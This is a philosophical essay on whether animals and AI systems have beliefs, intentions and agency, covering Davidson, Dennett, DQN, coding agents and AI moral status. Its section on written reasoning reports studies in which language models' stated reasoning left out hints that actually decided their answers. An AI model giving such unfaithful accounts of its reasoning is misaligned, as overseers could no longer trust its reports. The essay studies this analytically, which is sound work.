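To have a belief, an animal must be able to use information in more than one way. The philosophers Tobias Starzak and Albert Newen proposed four criteria for animal belief, beginning with the flexible use of information about the world (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, *What it means when animals have beliefs*, 2020). One of their examples is the scrub jay. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide peanuts and the worms they prefer. Four hours later, the jays mostly searched where they had hidden the worms. After about five days, jays that had learned that worms rot searched for the peanuts instead. They seem to have combined information about what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. If they could also deliberate, they could ask whether the worms were still good and consider the evidence before searching.

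Intention is harder to establish. Steward asks whether a bird building its first nest has any idea what the nest is for. If it doesn't, it may be wrong to say that it intends to build one, however carefully it builds. Preparing for a need it doesn't yet have would be better evidence that an animal has intentions. Caroline Raby and colleagues reported in 2007 that scrub jays do this. The jays had learned that they would get breakfast in one compartment and none in another. When they could store food the evening before, they put more of it in the compartment without breakfast. Having an intention usually also involves sticking to a plan and ruling out whatever conflicts with it, which the experiment didn't test. An intention that came from deliberating would be a choice in Aristotle's sense.

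In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) describes a cat and a child who both stop what they are doing, but only the child makes a reflective judgement. The cat is stalking a pigeon and retreats in fear when a large dog approaches. The child is reaching for an apple when her friend frowns and protests. She thinks that the apple is her friend's and that taking it would be wrong, and after a little more thought she leaves it. Stopping is poor evidence of reflective judgement. Giving her reason, or objecting when somebody else took an apple that wasn't theirs, would be better evidence. Even some deliberation may not involve such judgements, if rats can compare the arms of a maze without asking whether they have good reasons to prefer one.

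### Davidson on belief and language

It is fairly easy to accept that a cat has perceptions and desires, but Davidson denied that any creature without language has beliefs. Still, he admits in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that when a dog chases a squirrel through the woods and then barks at the wrong tree, it is easy to credit the dog with the belief that the squirrel is in that tree.

*Davidson on Believers* (Roskies, 2015) reconstructs Davidson's argument in three steps. Any creature that hopes, wants or fears that something is the case must have beliefs. To have beliefs, it must have the concept of a belief, and to have that concept, it must have language. Davidson relies on surprise to support the second step. He thinks that someone who is surprised realises that the world isn't as they believed it to be, which is a belief about a belief.

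Davidson supports the last step with the idea of triangulation, which Murphy's lecture notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate with two monkeys. Each screams when it sees a lion, and each notices the other's screams. One day, in poor light, one reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other can see both the lion and the wrong reaction, so it has an example of a mistake. Davidson thinks a creature can get the idea of being wrong only through this kind of exchange with another.

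Roskies replies that triangulation doesn't require speech, since the monkeys could do it by screaming and climbing trees. She also thinks the idea of an objective world can't come from triangulation, because a monkey must already see the other monkey as part of that world.

Her other evidence comes from children, and either way of reading it makes one of Davidson's steps false. Two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so they plainly have beliefs. But until about four, most fail the standard tests of whether they understand that someone else can have a false belief. If having the concept of belief requires passing these tests, young children have beliefs without the concept. Some researchers, including Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon in 2005, have reported that infants show this understanding before they can talk. If they are right, the concept doesn't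 need language.

He may have meant something weaker by "the concept of belief", such as grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies then cites Karen Wynn's experiments with five-month-old infants. Wynn put one toy behind a screen, then another, and lowered the screen. The infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. If this is surprise, infants can be surprised without language. But an infant could look longer because the scene doesn't match what it remembers, without thinking about its own expectations. Wynn's result therefore doesn't show that infants have even the weaker concept.

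Davidson's second step is doubtful even if he is right about surprise. The dog at the wrong tree seems to be mistaken about where the squirrel is, and it isn't clear why it would have to understand what a mistake is to make one. Davidson's broader view of thought gives a partial answer. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he says that beliefs, desires and intentions come only as a matched set. In *Representation and Interpretation*, he adds that we identify beliefs partly by their logical relations, so someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should also believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. One can reasonably doubt that a dog's beliefs form as rich a pattern as this. But a hungry dog that avoids a room where it would get a shock shows some of the pattern, and Davidson needs a further reason to say that only speakers show enough of it.

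### The dog and the bone

Stich raises a different problem, about what an animal's beliefs could be. He first argues that the reasons for thinking people have beliefs seem to apply to animals too. If a man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator and goes there hours later when he is thirsty, we explain his action by what he believes and wants. We can tell almost the same story about a dog, and it would be remarkable if the explanation were right only for the man.

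Suppose Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and starts pawing at the spot. We say he believes there is a bone there, but he has no idea what bones are for or where they come from. He wouldn't recognise the bones of the middle ear, and he couldn't tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in flavoured soy protein. Nobody would say a person this ignorant of bones had beliefs about them. Fido is just as ignorant of meat and yards, so we can't say what he believes.

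David Armstrong had suggested that we speak loosely when we say that Fido, a dog, believes something is a bone. In Armstrong's view, Fido has his own concept, which picks out roughly the same things as ours, and animal psychologists may one day find out exactly what it is. Stich imagines that they succeed and list all the shapes, textures and organic molecules that make Fido respond to something as a bone. He argues that it would still be wrong to say that Fido believes there is an object with those molecules in front of him, because Fido knows no chemistry. Stich concludes that more research wouldn't solve the problem, because we can state what somebody believes only if they share a large network of our beliefs, and Fido doesn't.

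Starzak and Newen's *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* lists Stich among those who argue that animals have no beliefs, but his conclusion was less definite. He points out that a scientist of the distant future might hold theories so unlike ours that we couldn't state them, and it would be absurd to say that she believed nothing. But if nobody can say what a dog believes, it is hard to see how its belief could be true or false. Stich thinks that our ordinary concept of belief includes both a role in producing behaviour and a content that we can state, and that it gives no answer when a mental state has one without the other.

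### Content without words

Stich's problem is less serious if a state can have non-conceptual content, which is content that its owner lacks the concepts to express. People can see a precise shade of green, for example, without having a concept of that shade. José Luis Bermúdez has used this idea to explain how infants and animals represent the world. In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), he also identifies what an animal believes with the conditions that would make its behaviour succeed. Fido's pawing will get him what he wants if something chewable and meaty is in that spot, so this is roughly what he believes. Describing his belief in these words doesn't imply that he has our concepts. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001) similarly proposes describing an animal's belief by the possible situations in which it would be true.

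This makes Fido's belief less specific than ours. If he would be just as happy with the soy-coated plastic, his belief is true when the plastic is there, and he hasn't made a mistake. That seems acceptable. Bermúdez thinks a creature needs language to think about its own thoughts, so Fido can believe things but can't consider whether he ought to believe them.

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives a different account of how content can matter without language. In one of his examples, a bird eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards avoids both monarchs and viceroys, which look much the same. Some state in the bird's brain indicates that a butterfly of this appearance is nearby. Learning connects the state to avoidance because it indicates this, so what the state represents helps to explain why the bird avoids the butterfly. Dretske doesn't extend this account to instinct.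 If the bird had inherited its avoidance, the explanation would lie in what happened to its ancestors, not in what the state had indicated to this bird. Müller draws a similar distinction between instinctive and learned impulses when deciding what is voluntary.

Dretske's account allows for mistakes if the bird's state represents the viceroy as a poisonous butterfly. But the bird's history fits equally well with a state that just represents an orange and black butterfly, in which case the bird is right about the viceroy. So some of Stich's difficulty remains. The account may also count some states as beliefs that psychologists would not. A rat that presses a lever purely from habit has learned to do so because of what some inner state indicated, yet it doesn't meet Heyes and Dickinson's criteria for belief and desire.

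### The intentional stance

Dennett thinks a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by asking what it would do given certain beliefs and goals. He calls this strategy the intentional stance. A person playing against a chess computer uses it when they expect the computer to protect its queen. In Dennett's view, if the strategy works, there is no further fact to discover, so we don't need to find a special kind of inner state. On this view, the cat clearly has beliefs and desires, whether or not it deliberates.

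Many philosophers object that this makes having a mind too easy. We could predict a thermostat's behavior by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is colder. People also see minds where there are none. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed volunteers a film of moving triangles and a circle, and most described the shapes as chasing, fighting or hiding.

Dennett has a partial answer. Steward reports his example of a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We could correctly predict that it won't move, but we knew that already, so the stance gains us nothing and lecterns are excluded. The thermostat is a harder case, and Dennett accepts it as a very simple system of the same general kind as cats. He would say the two differ in how much we gain by using the stance, because we can easily predict a thermostat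 from its wiring.

Realists, who think that beliefs are inner states of the right kind, won't be satisfied with this. Fellows, in *Animal Belief*, agrees that the best way to explain why a dog rushes up to a bone-shaped piece of plastic may be to treat the dog as if it believed there was a bone there, but denies that it literally believes this. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that could carry on any conversation by looking up stored replies. The stance would predict its replies very well, although the machine wouldn't be working anything out. This is a good reason to think that predictive success isn't enough, and that how a system produces its behaviour matters too. If Dennett is right anyway, we can infer mind from action much more safely, but only because having a mind requires so little.

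### O'Brien on intentional agents

O'Brien looks for a standard between Dennett's generous one and the demand that agents be able to assess their reasons. She starts from the idea that intentional agents can behave purposefully, and that representational states such as beliefs and desires help to produce and guide this behaviour.

Bees may meet these conditions. O'Brien imagines a bee that keeps trying to fly to nectar despite abundant evidence that it can't get past a barrier. Registering the nectar directly triggers the flying, without any desire. She therefore adds that an intentional agent must be able to change its behaviour when it meets an obstacle. To do this, it must be able to revise its information rationally, and it must have desires that it can stop acting on when they can't be satisfied. It needn't always use these abilities, since people who act compulsively are still intentional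 agents.

O'Brien also thinks that an agent must be somewhat independent of the desires that nature or a designer gave it, and that this independence can't just be chance. She imagines a computer with an 80% chance of suppressing a built-in desire and a 20% chance of acting on it. Its designer doesn't determine which happens, but it isn't clear that the computer controls it either. So she adds that the agent must be the one exercising control, and leaves open whether causes inside the agent can explain that control.

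She says the cat plausibly meets all these conditions, but her example doesn't show that the cat is independent in the required way. The cat stops wanting to chase the pigeon because it sees a dog, and its fear of large dogs may be as much a part of its nature as its interest in pigeons. The example would be better if the cat held back with no dog in sight.

### Acting and feeling

O'Brien tentatively adds that there must be something it is like to be an intentional agent, and that these feelings must help to guide what it does. This would give the cat and the child something important in common, since the pigeon looks tempting to the cat and the apple looks tempting to the child. But she allows that there might be agents that feel nothing. If she is right that intentional agency requires feelings, every intentional agent is conscious, and we would need evidence that something has feelings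 before we could call it an intentional agent.

Guided movement by itself is weak evidence. Kenneth Parks apparently drove while sleepwalking. More controlled evidence comes from a patient known as DF, who could no longer recognise objects by their shape after carbon monoxide poisoning. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes how David Milner and colleagues tested her using an upright disc with a large slot, which they turned to random angles. When they asked her to describe or otherwise show the slot's angle, her answers had little or no relation to the real one. But when they asked her to put her hand or a card into the slot, she did it easily, and video recordings showed her hand turning the right way from the start of the movement.

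To test whether DF just had trouble putting angles into words, Melvyn Goodale and colleagues had her hold a plaque and turn it to match the slot while keeping her arm still. She couldn't, though she could post the same plaque through the slot accurately. Milner and Goodale concluded that the brain has one visual pathway for recognising things, which was badly damaged in DF, and another for controlling movements, which still worked.

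Critics have questioned how well DF's second pathway worked. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, report that she was much worse at reaching for things at the edge of her vision. This may mean that some movements need the damaged pathway, or that the second pathway was damaged too. Thomas Schenk also argued that touch helped her in the grasping experiments, because she felt each object when she picked it up but not when she judged its size. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* replies that when people can't touch the object, their movements are more like miming a grasp than grasping. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, still treat DF as key evidence for two pathways. Touch seems unlikely to explain the posting results. Feeling the slot might have helped DF adjust her movements in general, but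 it couldn't tell her what angle the slot would be at next.

So vision can probably guide a person's hand using a feature they can't report. But this doesn't show that anyone can act without being conscious. DF was awake, could see colours and textures, and knew that she was posting a card. She may also have had some experience of the angle that she couldn't use when answering questions about it. And according to *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds*, she was good at grasping objects but poor at choosing the part suited to their use, such as a hammer's handle. So whatever she had lost affected what she could do with objects.

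A spider's accurate leg placement gives us little evidence about whether it feels anything, just as DF's accurate hand movements gave her doctors little evidence about what she saw. Other behaviour can be better evidence. In 2000, T. C. Danbury and colleagues gave chickens a choice between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller, and found that lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy ones did. The lame birds might have learned this preference without feeling anything, but it is harder to explain without pain than an accurate step is.

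## Artificial systems that act without deliberating

Engineers choose the rule by which a program learns and the experience it learns from, so they have a much fuller record of how its behavior developed than anyone has of how a lame hen came to prefer drugged feed. This makes it easier to ask which kind of learning, if any, turns a mechanism into something that acts. Computer scientists already use the word "agent" for one kind of program, the reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. A reward here is only a number, such as a game score, and the program need not feel anything when it receives one.

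### Learning to play and learning to label

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learners are agents, as computer scientists say, but that programs which learn only from labelled examples aren't. He starts from Dretske's theory, according to which a system acts when it has learned to behave in some way because an inner state indicates something about its surroundings. AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, seems to meet this condition. During training, it assigns each category a probability for a given picture, and an algorithm then adjusts its connections to make the correct label more probable next time. Eventually some pattern of activity inside AlexNet indicates pandas, and it outputs "panda" because the pattern indicates pandas. But AlexNet doesn't pursue a goal. It has a function without being an agent,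 as a heart does.

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, which reached human-level performance on Atari video games in 2015. DQN receives the picture on the screen and the score. Nobody tells it which move was right, and its moves affect what it sees next. Some moves earn nothing but lead to positions where points are available, so DQN has to learn what moves are worth from what follows them. After each move, it adjusts its estimate of that move's value in proportion to

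reward + discount × value of the best next move − value of this move.

Suppose opening a door earns 100 points and ends the game, but the player must first fetch a key, which earns nothing. All the values start at 0, the discount is 0.9, and the learner adds half of the result above to its estimate each time. When it first opens the door, the value of opening it rises to 0.5 × (100 + 0 − 0) = 50. When it fetches the key in the next game, the value of fetching it rises to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 50 − 0) = 22.5. The learner now ranks fetching the key above taking a coin that earns 10 points and leads to no further points, although fetching the key has never earned a point.

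Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, because the program makes a move because of what that move makes possible later. He thinks DQN is an agent for this reason. AlexNet can't behave instrumentally, because its answers don't affect which picture comes next. Even if they did, its training wouldn't account for the effect.

Butlin's account seems to have the awkward consequence that two programs could make all the same moves and differ in whether they act. Suppose an engineer uses AlexNet's method to train a second network to label each Atari screen with the move DQN would make. A good enough copy fetches the key whenever DQN does, but its training took no account of what fetching the key leads to. The account seems to imply that DQN acts and the copy doesn't. Butlin might accept this, since he thinks having a goal depends on the right history, or he might say that the copy inherits DQN's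 goal. The question matters for language models, which are first trained to continue human text.

DQN is a model-free learner. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that programs which search ahead using a model of their surroundings can do more than model-free learners. They represent what each move would lead to and how good that would be, and Butlin thinks we may reasonably say they act for reasons. If deliberating is comparing options in light of a goal, these programs arguably deliberate too, whereas DQN does not because it only looks up stored values.

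Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that calculating the likely results of actions isn't enough for a system to have reasons. The human brain also calculates the likely results of movements, in ways the person can't notice or reflect on, and we don't count these calculations as the person's reasons. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can consider its reasons as reasons, though he leaves open whether there are other ways to do so. The comparison with the brain is a weaker objection than it seems. When someone reaches for a cup, the calculations in their motor system aren't their reasons partly because they have a separate reason, thirst. A program that plays Go by searching ahead has nothing apart from its search that could be its reason instead, just as a spider has little besides the systems that move its legs. Dung's condition is reasonable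 for acting in the full sense, but we can explain why the program chose one move over another without assuming that the program meets it.

### Intent without a model

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even a learner like DQN can have intent. Once trained, such a program simply looks up what to do in its current situation. Ashton and Franklin compare this to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, effortless thinking, though they warn that psychologists disagree about whether the mind has two such systems. They point out that people can act intentionally from habit, so intent doesn't require planning at the time.

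Ashton and Franklin also use the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition of intent. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't require a plan. They find it plausible that a program wants what its designers directly reward it for.

Ashton and Franklin's motive is partly practical. Competition law often forbids conduct intended to drive other companies out of business, and fraud usually involves an intention to deceive. If algorithms can't have intent, nobody can enforce such laws against what they do. They also consider whether a model-free program is in the position of a defendant like Kenneth Parks, who did something without being aware of it. If it is, perhaps it can't act intentionally.

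The belief in Duff's definition is the difficult part. The program has stored the number 22.5 for fetching the key, but nothing about the key leading to a door. If the programmer made the door worthless overnight, the program would still go for the key the next morning. By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, it has neither the required belief nor the required desire. The appeal to habit doesn't help much either. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who allows habitual acts to be intentional if the person once formed a relevant conscious intention. The driver who brakes at a red light formed such an intention when he decided to drive to work, but DQN never formed one.

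A court could still investigate why a program acted as it did. Suppose a pricing program learns only from profits, and it cuts prices whenever a small rival appears because earlier cuts drove rivals away and profits then rose. The program may have no belief about rivals, but it cuts prices *because* doing so gets rid of them, in Butlin's instrumental sense. Lawmakers could treat this as enough for liability without equating it with human intent.

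### Degrees and dimensions of agency

DQN's case suggests that simply classing a system as an agent or not leaves out a good deal. In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) objects that the standard theories don't distinguish between artificial systems. He argues that Davidson's theory excludes them all, since none has beliefs and desires that arise from within it, while a broad theory that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 includes them all. He wants a scale between these extremes, and his main candidate for a middle position is what psychologists call a minimal theory of mind. A creature has this if it can track which goals others are pursuing and which objects they have encountered, without representing their beliefs as beliefs. Longin chose it because it explains how young children and apes manage some tasks that seem to require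 an understanding of belief.

He is right that a robot vacuum cleaner and a medical diagnosis program differ in ways that both theories miss. But keeping track of others is a strange measure of agency in general, because a solitary animal that has no interest in what others want can still hunt and build.

Dung avoids having to put everything on one scale. He describes a system's agency by five dimensions:

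- **Goal-directedness.** At the lowest level, there are states that the system seeks out or maintains despite disturbances, so that it helps to predict its behaviour by attributing goals to it. At a higher level, it chooses actions by representing outcomes and their value.
- **Autonomy.** The system starts its own behaviour. It is more autonomous the more it relies on what it has learned and the less on what its designer built in.
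- **Efficacy.** It affects the world directly, without needing someone else to carry out its suggestions.
- **Planning.** It has learned that some things are worth getting for the sake of others. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
- **Intentionality.** It acts for reasons, in Dung's demanding sense.

A system with no goal-directedness isn't an agent. The other four dimensions of agency can vary independently. On Dung's account, we can say one system is more of an agent than another only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on some.

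The table applies Dung's criteria to a simple thermostat, DQN, and a 2026 coding agent. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read and edit files, run programs and see the results. Dung doesn't discuss thermostats, and his remarks about language models concern models from about 2023, so some of these judgements are open to dispute.

| Dimension | Thermostat | DQN | Coding agent (2026) |
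|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal, if any | Minimal, as it acts on stored values | At least minimal, and probably higher when it compares likely results |
| Autonomy | Starts itself but doesn't learn | Starts itself and learns how to play, but not what to aim at | Needs a request, then chooses its own steps |
| Efficacy | Fairly high, as it heats a real room unaided | Low, as it affects only a game | High on computers if nobody has to approve each step |
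| Planning | None | Minimal | Considerable |
| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed |

The thermostat does better than DQN on efficacy and worse on planning, so Dung's rule doesn't rank either as more of an agent. That seems right, but his account is less helpful about where agency begins. Dung excludes the pocket calculator because it doesn't seek out or maintain anything. A thermostat does maintain a temperature, and the only reason to doubt that talk of goals helps us predict its behavior is that its wiring is so simple.

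Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, use a similar scheme with seven capacities, including representation, learning and planning. They count a sponge larva that swims towards light and a vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room as low-level agents. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think such schemes obscure an important distinction between those we take to be agents like ourselves, whom we trust and hold responsible, and machines, which we only rely on. To make this distinction, we need to know whether something is an agent, which a list of agent-like qualities doesn't settle.

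### Explaining a machine by its choices

Much of the recent argument is about language models, which first learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of texts. Developers then usually train them further with rewards, such as for giving answers that people prefer or solving problems correctly. The first stage resembles AlexNet's training and, by Butlin's criterion, gives the model no goals. Later training may give it goals if it rewards whole sequences of steps in which early steps are useful because they prepare for later ones. Butlin's paper is about simpler systems, but extending its criterion to language models seems fair.

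List (2025) argues more generally, in *Can AI systems have free will?*, that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does through states such as beliefs and goals. He says we should test whether a machine meets these conditions by asking whether supposing that it does best explains its behaviour. This resembles Dennett's stance, except that List takes the success of such explanations as evidence of agency and not as what agency consists in. He doesn't require deliberation, because he says a system can evaluate its options in ways that range from slow and deliberative to "fast and instinctive".

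Some people object that a language model only produces statistically likely words. List replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that accurate beliefs about the world may be very useful for predicting words. He also cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that parts of a language model reliably encoded where places are and when events happened. Their finding is good evidence that such models represent things, though representing facts like these doesn't involve wanting anything.

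List also has to explain how a program whose steps are deterministic could have alternatives. He answers that the state of the hardware may fix what happens next even though, at the level of the system's beliefs and goals, more than one course is open. Steward would not accept this, because she requires that the past and the laws of nature leave the matter open at every level. But a critic who rejects List's answer for machines because their parts are deterministic would also have to reject it for people if human neurons turned out to be deterministic.

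List denies free will to thermostats and simple chess computers because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choice. This standard makes his verdict on language models less secure than it may seem. Nobody can yet explain in detail how a large model's billions of connections produce a particular answer, so we explain the answer by what the model "wants" and "thinks". If researchers found a manageable explanation in other terms, the evidence that the model is an agent would be weaker, even though the model had not changed. His condition about control is a better test. If a model booked a train because its goal was to save money, changing that goal inside the model should change the booking, and researchers can sometimes alter a model's inner states in this way.

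Many language models do nothing until someone gives them a prompt. Dung takes this as a lack of autonomy, and Sven Nyholm argues that we should see machines and the people who direct them as acting together. List compares a model waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant. A closer comparison is a waiter who brings coffee only when a customer orders it. The order explains why he goes to the kitchen, but he still walks there himself and steps around a chair on the way. Similarly, what a model does after the prompt is better evidence about its agency than the fact that it was prompted.

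### Goals of its own

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) admit that language models easily count as agents if minds are just systems that draw inferences from representations. They reject that view of the mind and instead use three conditions for agency from Barandiaran's earlier work. An agent must produce or sustain itself as a distinct individual. This process must give it norms, so that things can go well or badly for it. It must also be the source of its interaction with its surroundings.

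A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, sugar is good for it because its metabolism needs sugar to continue, and it regulates its own swimming. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, ChatGPT doesn't meet the first two, because people maintain it and engineers chose the error measure that defines its success. They think it partly fails the third as well, because it reacts to prompts and keeps no trace of a conversation apart from the text. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and depends on notes to himself.

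Longin applied the same three conditions in 2020 and concluded that every artificial system meets them. He thought that a program has norms if a programmer gives it a goal, which isn't what Barandiaran meant. Aquinas made a similar point when he traced the order in a clock's movements to the clockmaker. Barandiaran and Almendros have the better reading of the conditions, but the conditions may still be wrong. They exclude any machine that doesn't maintain itself, however well it pursues its task. Someone who thinks that guiding behaviour towards an end is enough for acting has no reason to accept that exclusion.

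They have a partial answer, since they allow that agents can sustain themselves in ways other than metabolism. A person is also a network of habits that sustains itself through the person's actions, and this gives people goals beyond staying alive. A patient on life support can therefore still act when he signs a letter. But a coding agent that writes notes about its work and consults them the next day also uses its past actions to shape its future ones. The difference is that nothing obviously goes wrong for the agent if someone deletes the notes.

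Chai and Railton's claims about ability have become outdated faster. In the 2025 version of their paper, they say that language models remain far behind people on tests of acting over many steps and are poor at complex plans. To show how a small error can ruin a plan, they give the example of a cake that ends up in the fridge instead of the oven, even though the recipe and its execution were 98% accurate. If each of fifty steps has a 98% chance of going right and nothing corrects mistakes, all fifty go right only about 36% of the time (0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36). In the 2026 update, however, they count coding agents among the most commercially mature systems of this kind and say that people already use them in software engineering and research. They still don't know whether making models larger will be enough for reliable planning over many steps.

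The calculation about the cake also assumes that nobody looks in the fridge. A coding agent can check its work by running the program it has written, and if the program crashes, it can change the faulty line. This is very close to guidance in Frankfurt's sense. Barandiaran and Almendros say that models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. That was doubtful even when they revised their paper, because DeepSeek had reported in January 2025 that a model it trained with rewards had begun to go back over its earlier steps unasked.

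Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say which part of ChatGPT would be the agent. It could be the text, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware. A coding agent also includes software that runs the program and passes the results back to the model. Without that software the model couldn't detect the crash or change the file, so the best candidate for an agent is the model and the software together. Chai and Railton agree that a language model alone can act only in response to prompts. They think a system built on one can act, for instance by checking what is on at the cinema, considering what its user likes and buying a ticket.

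Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's requirements are easier for a machine to meet than Barandiaran's. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil borrow Steward's idea that some things are up to an agent. For example, a cat can decide whether to push a glass off the table but not whether to shed hair. They hold that what is up to an agent depends on its surroundings, its abilities, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. In 2024 they concluded that language models weren't agents yet, citing the models' tendency to invent facts as one sign of this. That is weak evidence, because people also say false things with confidence.

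Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggested that engineers might create an agent by combining two existing projects. One gave simulated characters a memory of their past, and the other, called Coscientist, let a language model design and carry out chemistry experiments. In July 2026 Chai and Railton wrote that most modern AI agents already have components for memory, planning, using tools and adapting as they go, so it is doubtful that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's conclusion still holds by their own standard. They could reply that an agent must also form its own goals, since Chai and Railton say that people still mostly specify these systems' goals and the systems choose the steps towards them.

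There is a fairly good case that a coding agent of 2026 acts in the intermediate sense, if that only requires a system to guide its own behaviour towards an end. The case is weak if the end must matter to the system, and better test results won't strengthen it.

### Is written reasoning deliberation?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Suppose a model has to book a flight that will get its user to a meeting at ten. It writes that the cheap flight lands at eleven and the expensive one at eight, rules out the cheap one, and books the other. This looks like deliberation as Aristotle described it, because the model starts from an end and looks for a means.

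A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't first reason in writing about each word it produces. The text could still count as deliberation, because Arpaly and Schroeder's regress argument shows that human deliberation also depends on steps people don't deliberate about. But it counts only if it helps determine what the model does. It might instead justify an action that the model's internal computation had already determined.

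Tamera Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answers in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had a model reason in writing about eight kinds of multiple-choice question, then either cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once or inserted a mistake. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three kinds of question, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The researchers also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, which gave the model the same extra room for calculation without any content. This didn't improve its answers, so where the reasoning helped, its content seems to have mattered.

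The model may not have needed to reason about the easier questions, just as most adults don't need to work out seven times eight. In that case, the written reasoning affected its answers to only some of the questions. Larger models, for which more questions are easy, relied less on their reasoning on most of the tasks.

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed that something outside a model's written reasoning can also decide its answer. They gave two models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models tended to choose A, and this and similar hints lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Their written reasoning gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers. Only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers checked mentioned the pattern or hint.

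Models trained to reason in writing do somewhat better. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, responded later that year with more complicated hints, which the models could use only by working through them. The models' written reasoning nearly always showed this work.

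An explanation that leaves out an influence doesn't show a failure to deliberate. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were actually identical. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nearly all of them denied that position had mattered. We don't conclude from this that people never deliberate. The experiments with hints show that a model's text can leave out some of the reasons for its answer. Lanham's experiments give more direct evidence about whether the text contributes to the answer.

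To show that the model booking a flight was deliberating, researchers would have to change a consideration and check that the choice changes as that consideration warrants. The model should book the cheap flight if they alter the text to say that it lands at nine, and its choice should stay the same if they instead alter something equally prominent but irrelevant, such as the colour of the plane. They would also have to check that the model hadn't settled on a flight before it began writing, perhaps by measuring its inner states. These tests could give different results for different decisions. The published figures above come from models of 2023 and 2025, so we can't infer from them how often the text determines the choice in models of late 2026.

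If the text turned out not to affect the booking, the model might still have compared the flights in its internal calculations, much as people often weigh options silently. If the text did determine the booking, the model would have deliberated, but it might not have made a choice in Aristotle's sense, because such a choice has to start from a wish of its own, and the wish to reach the meeting on time belongs to the user.

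### Agency and moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. According to Dung, the dominant view is that this depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Several philosophers are now sympathetic to the idea that some form of agency would be enough, even without sentience. Dung doesn't commit to this idea, and has defended the importance of sentience elsewhere, but he uses his dimensions of agency to ask which form could be enough.

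Minimal goal-directedness isn't enough to make a system's interests matter morally, because a system can pursue a goal without success mattering to it. Planning gives a system interests in the more distant future, which may be part of what makes death bad, but an interest doesn't start to matter just because it concerns the distant future. Dung's best candidate is the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them. A being that does this cares about its interests, and that care might make them matter morally.

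In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo, Butlin and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic", and they discuss both as routes to moral status. By "robustly agentic" they mean, roughly, able to set and pursue goals through states like beliefs, desires and intentions, perhaps with an ability to reflect on those states. They don't claim that any system already has moral status. Because nobody can rule out either route, they recommend that AI companies acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

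Someone who thinks moral status requires sentience will reply that agency without feeling gives a machine no moral claim on us. If a chess program has no experiences, losing isn't bad for it, however hard it "tries" to win. Making the program more sophisticated doesn't obviously change this. A system might reflect on its goals, endorse them and defend them in writing, and still feel nothing when someone switches it off. Dung's phrase "attitude of care" is persuasive partly because the people we know who care about things also have feelings about them.

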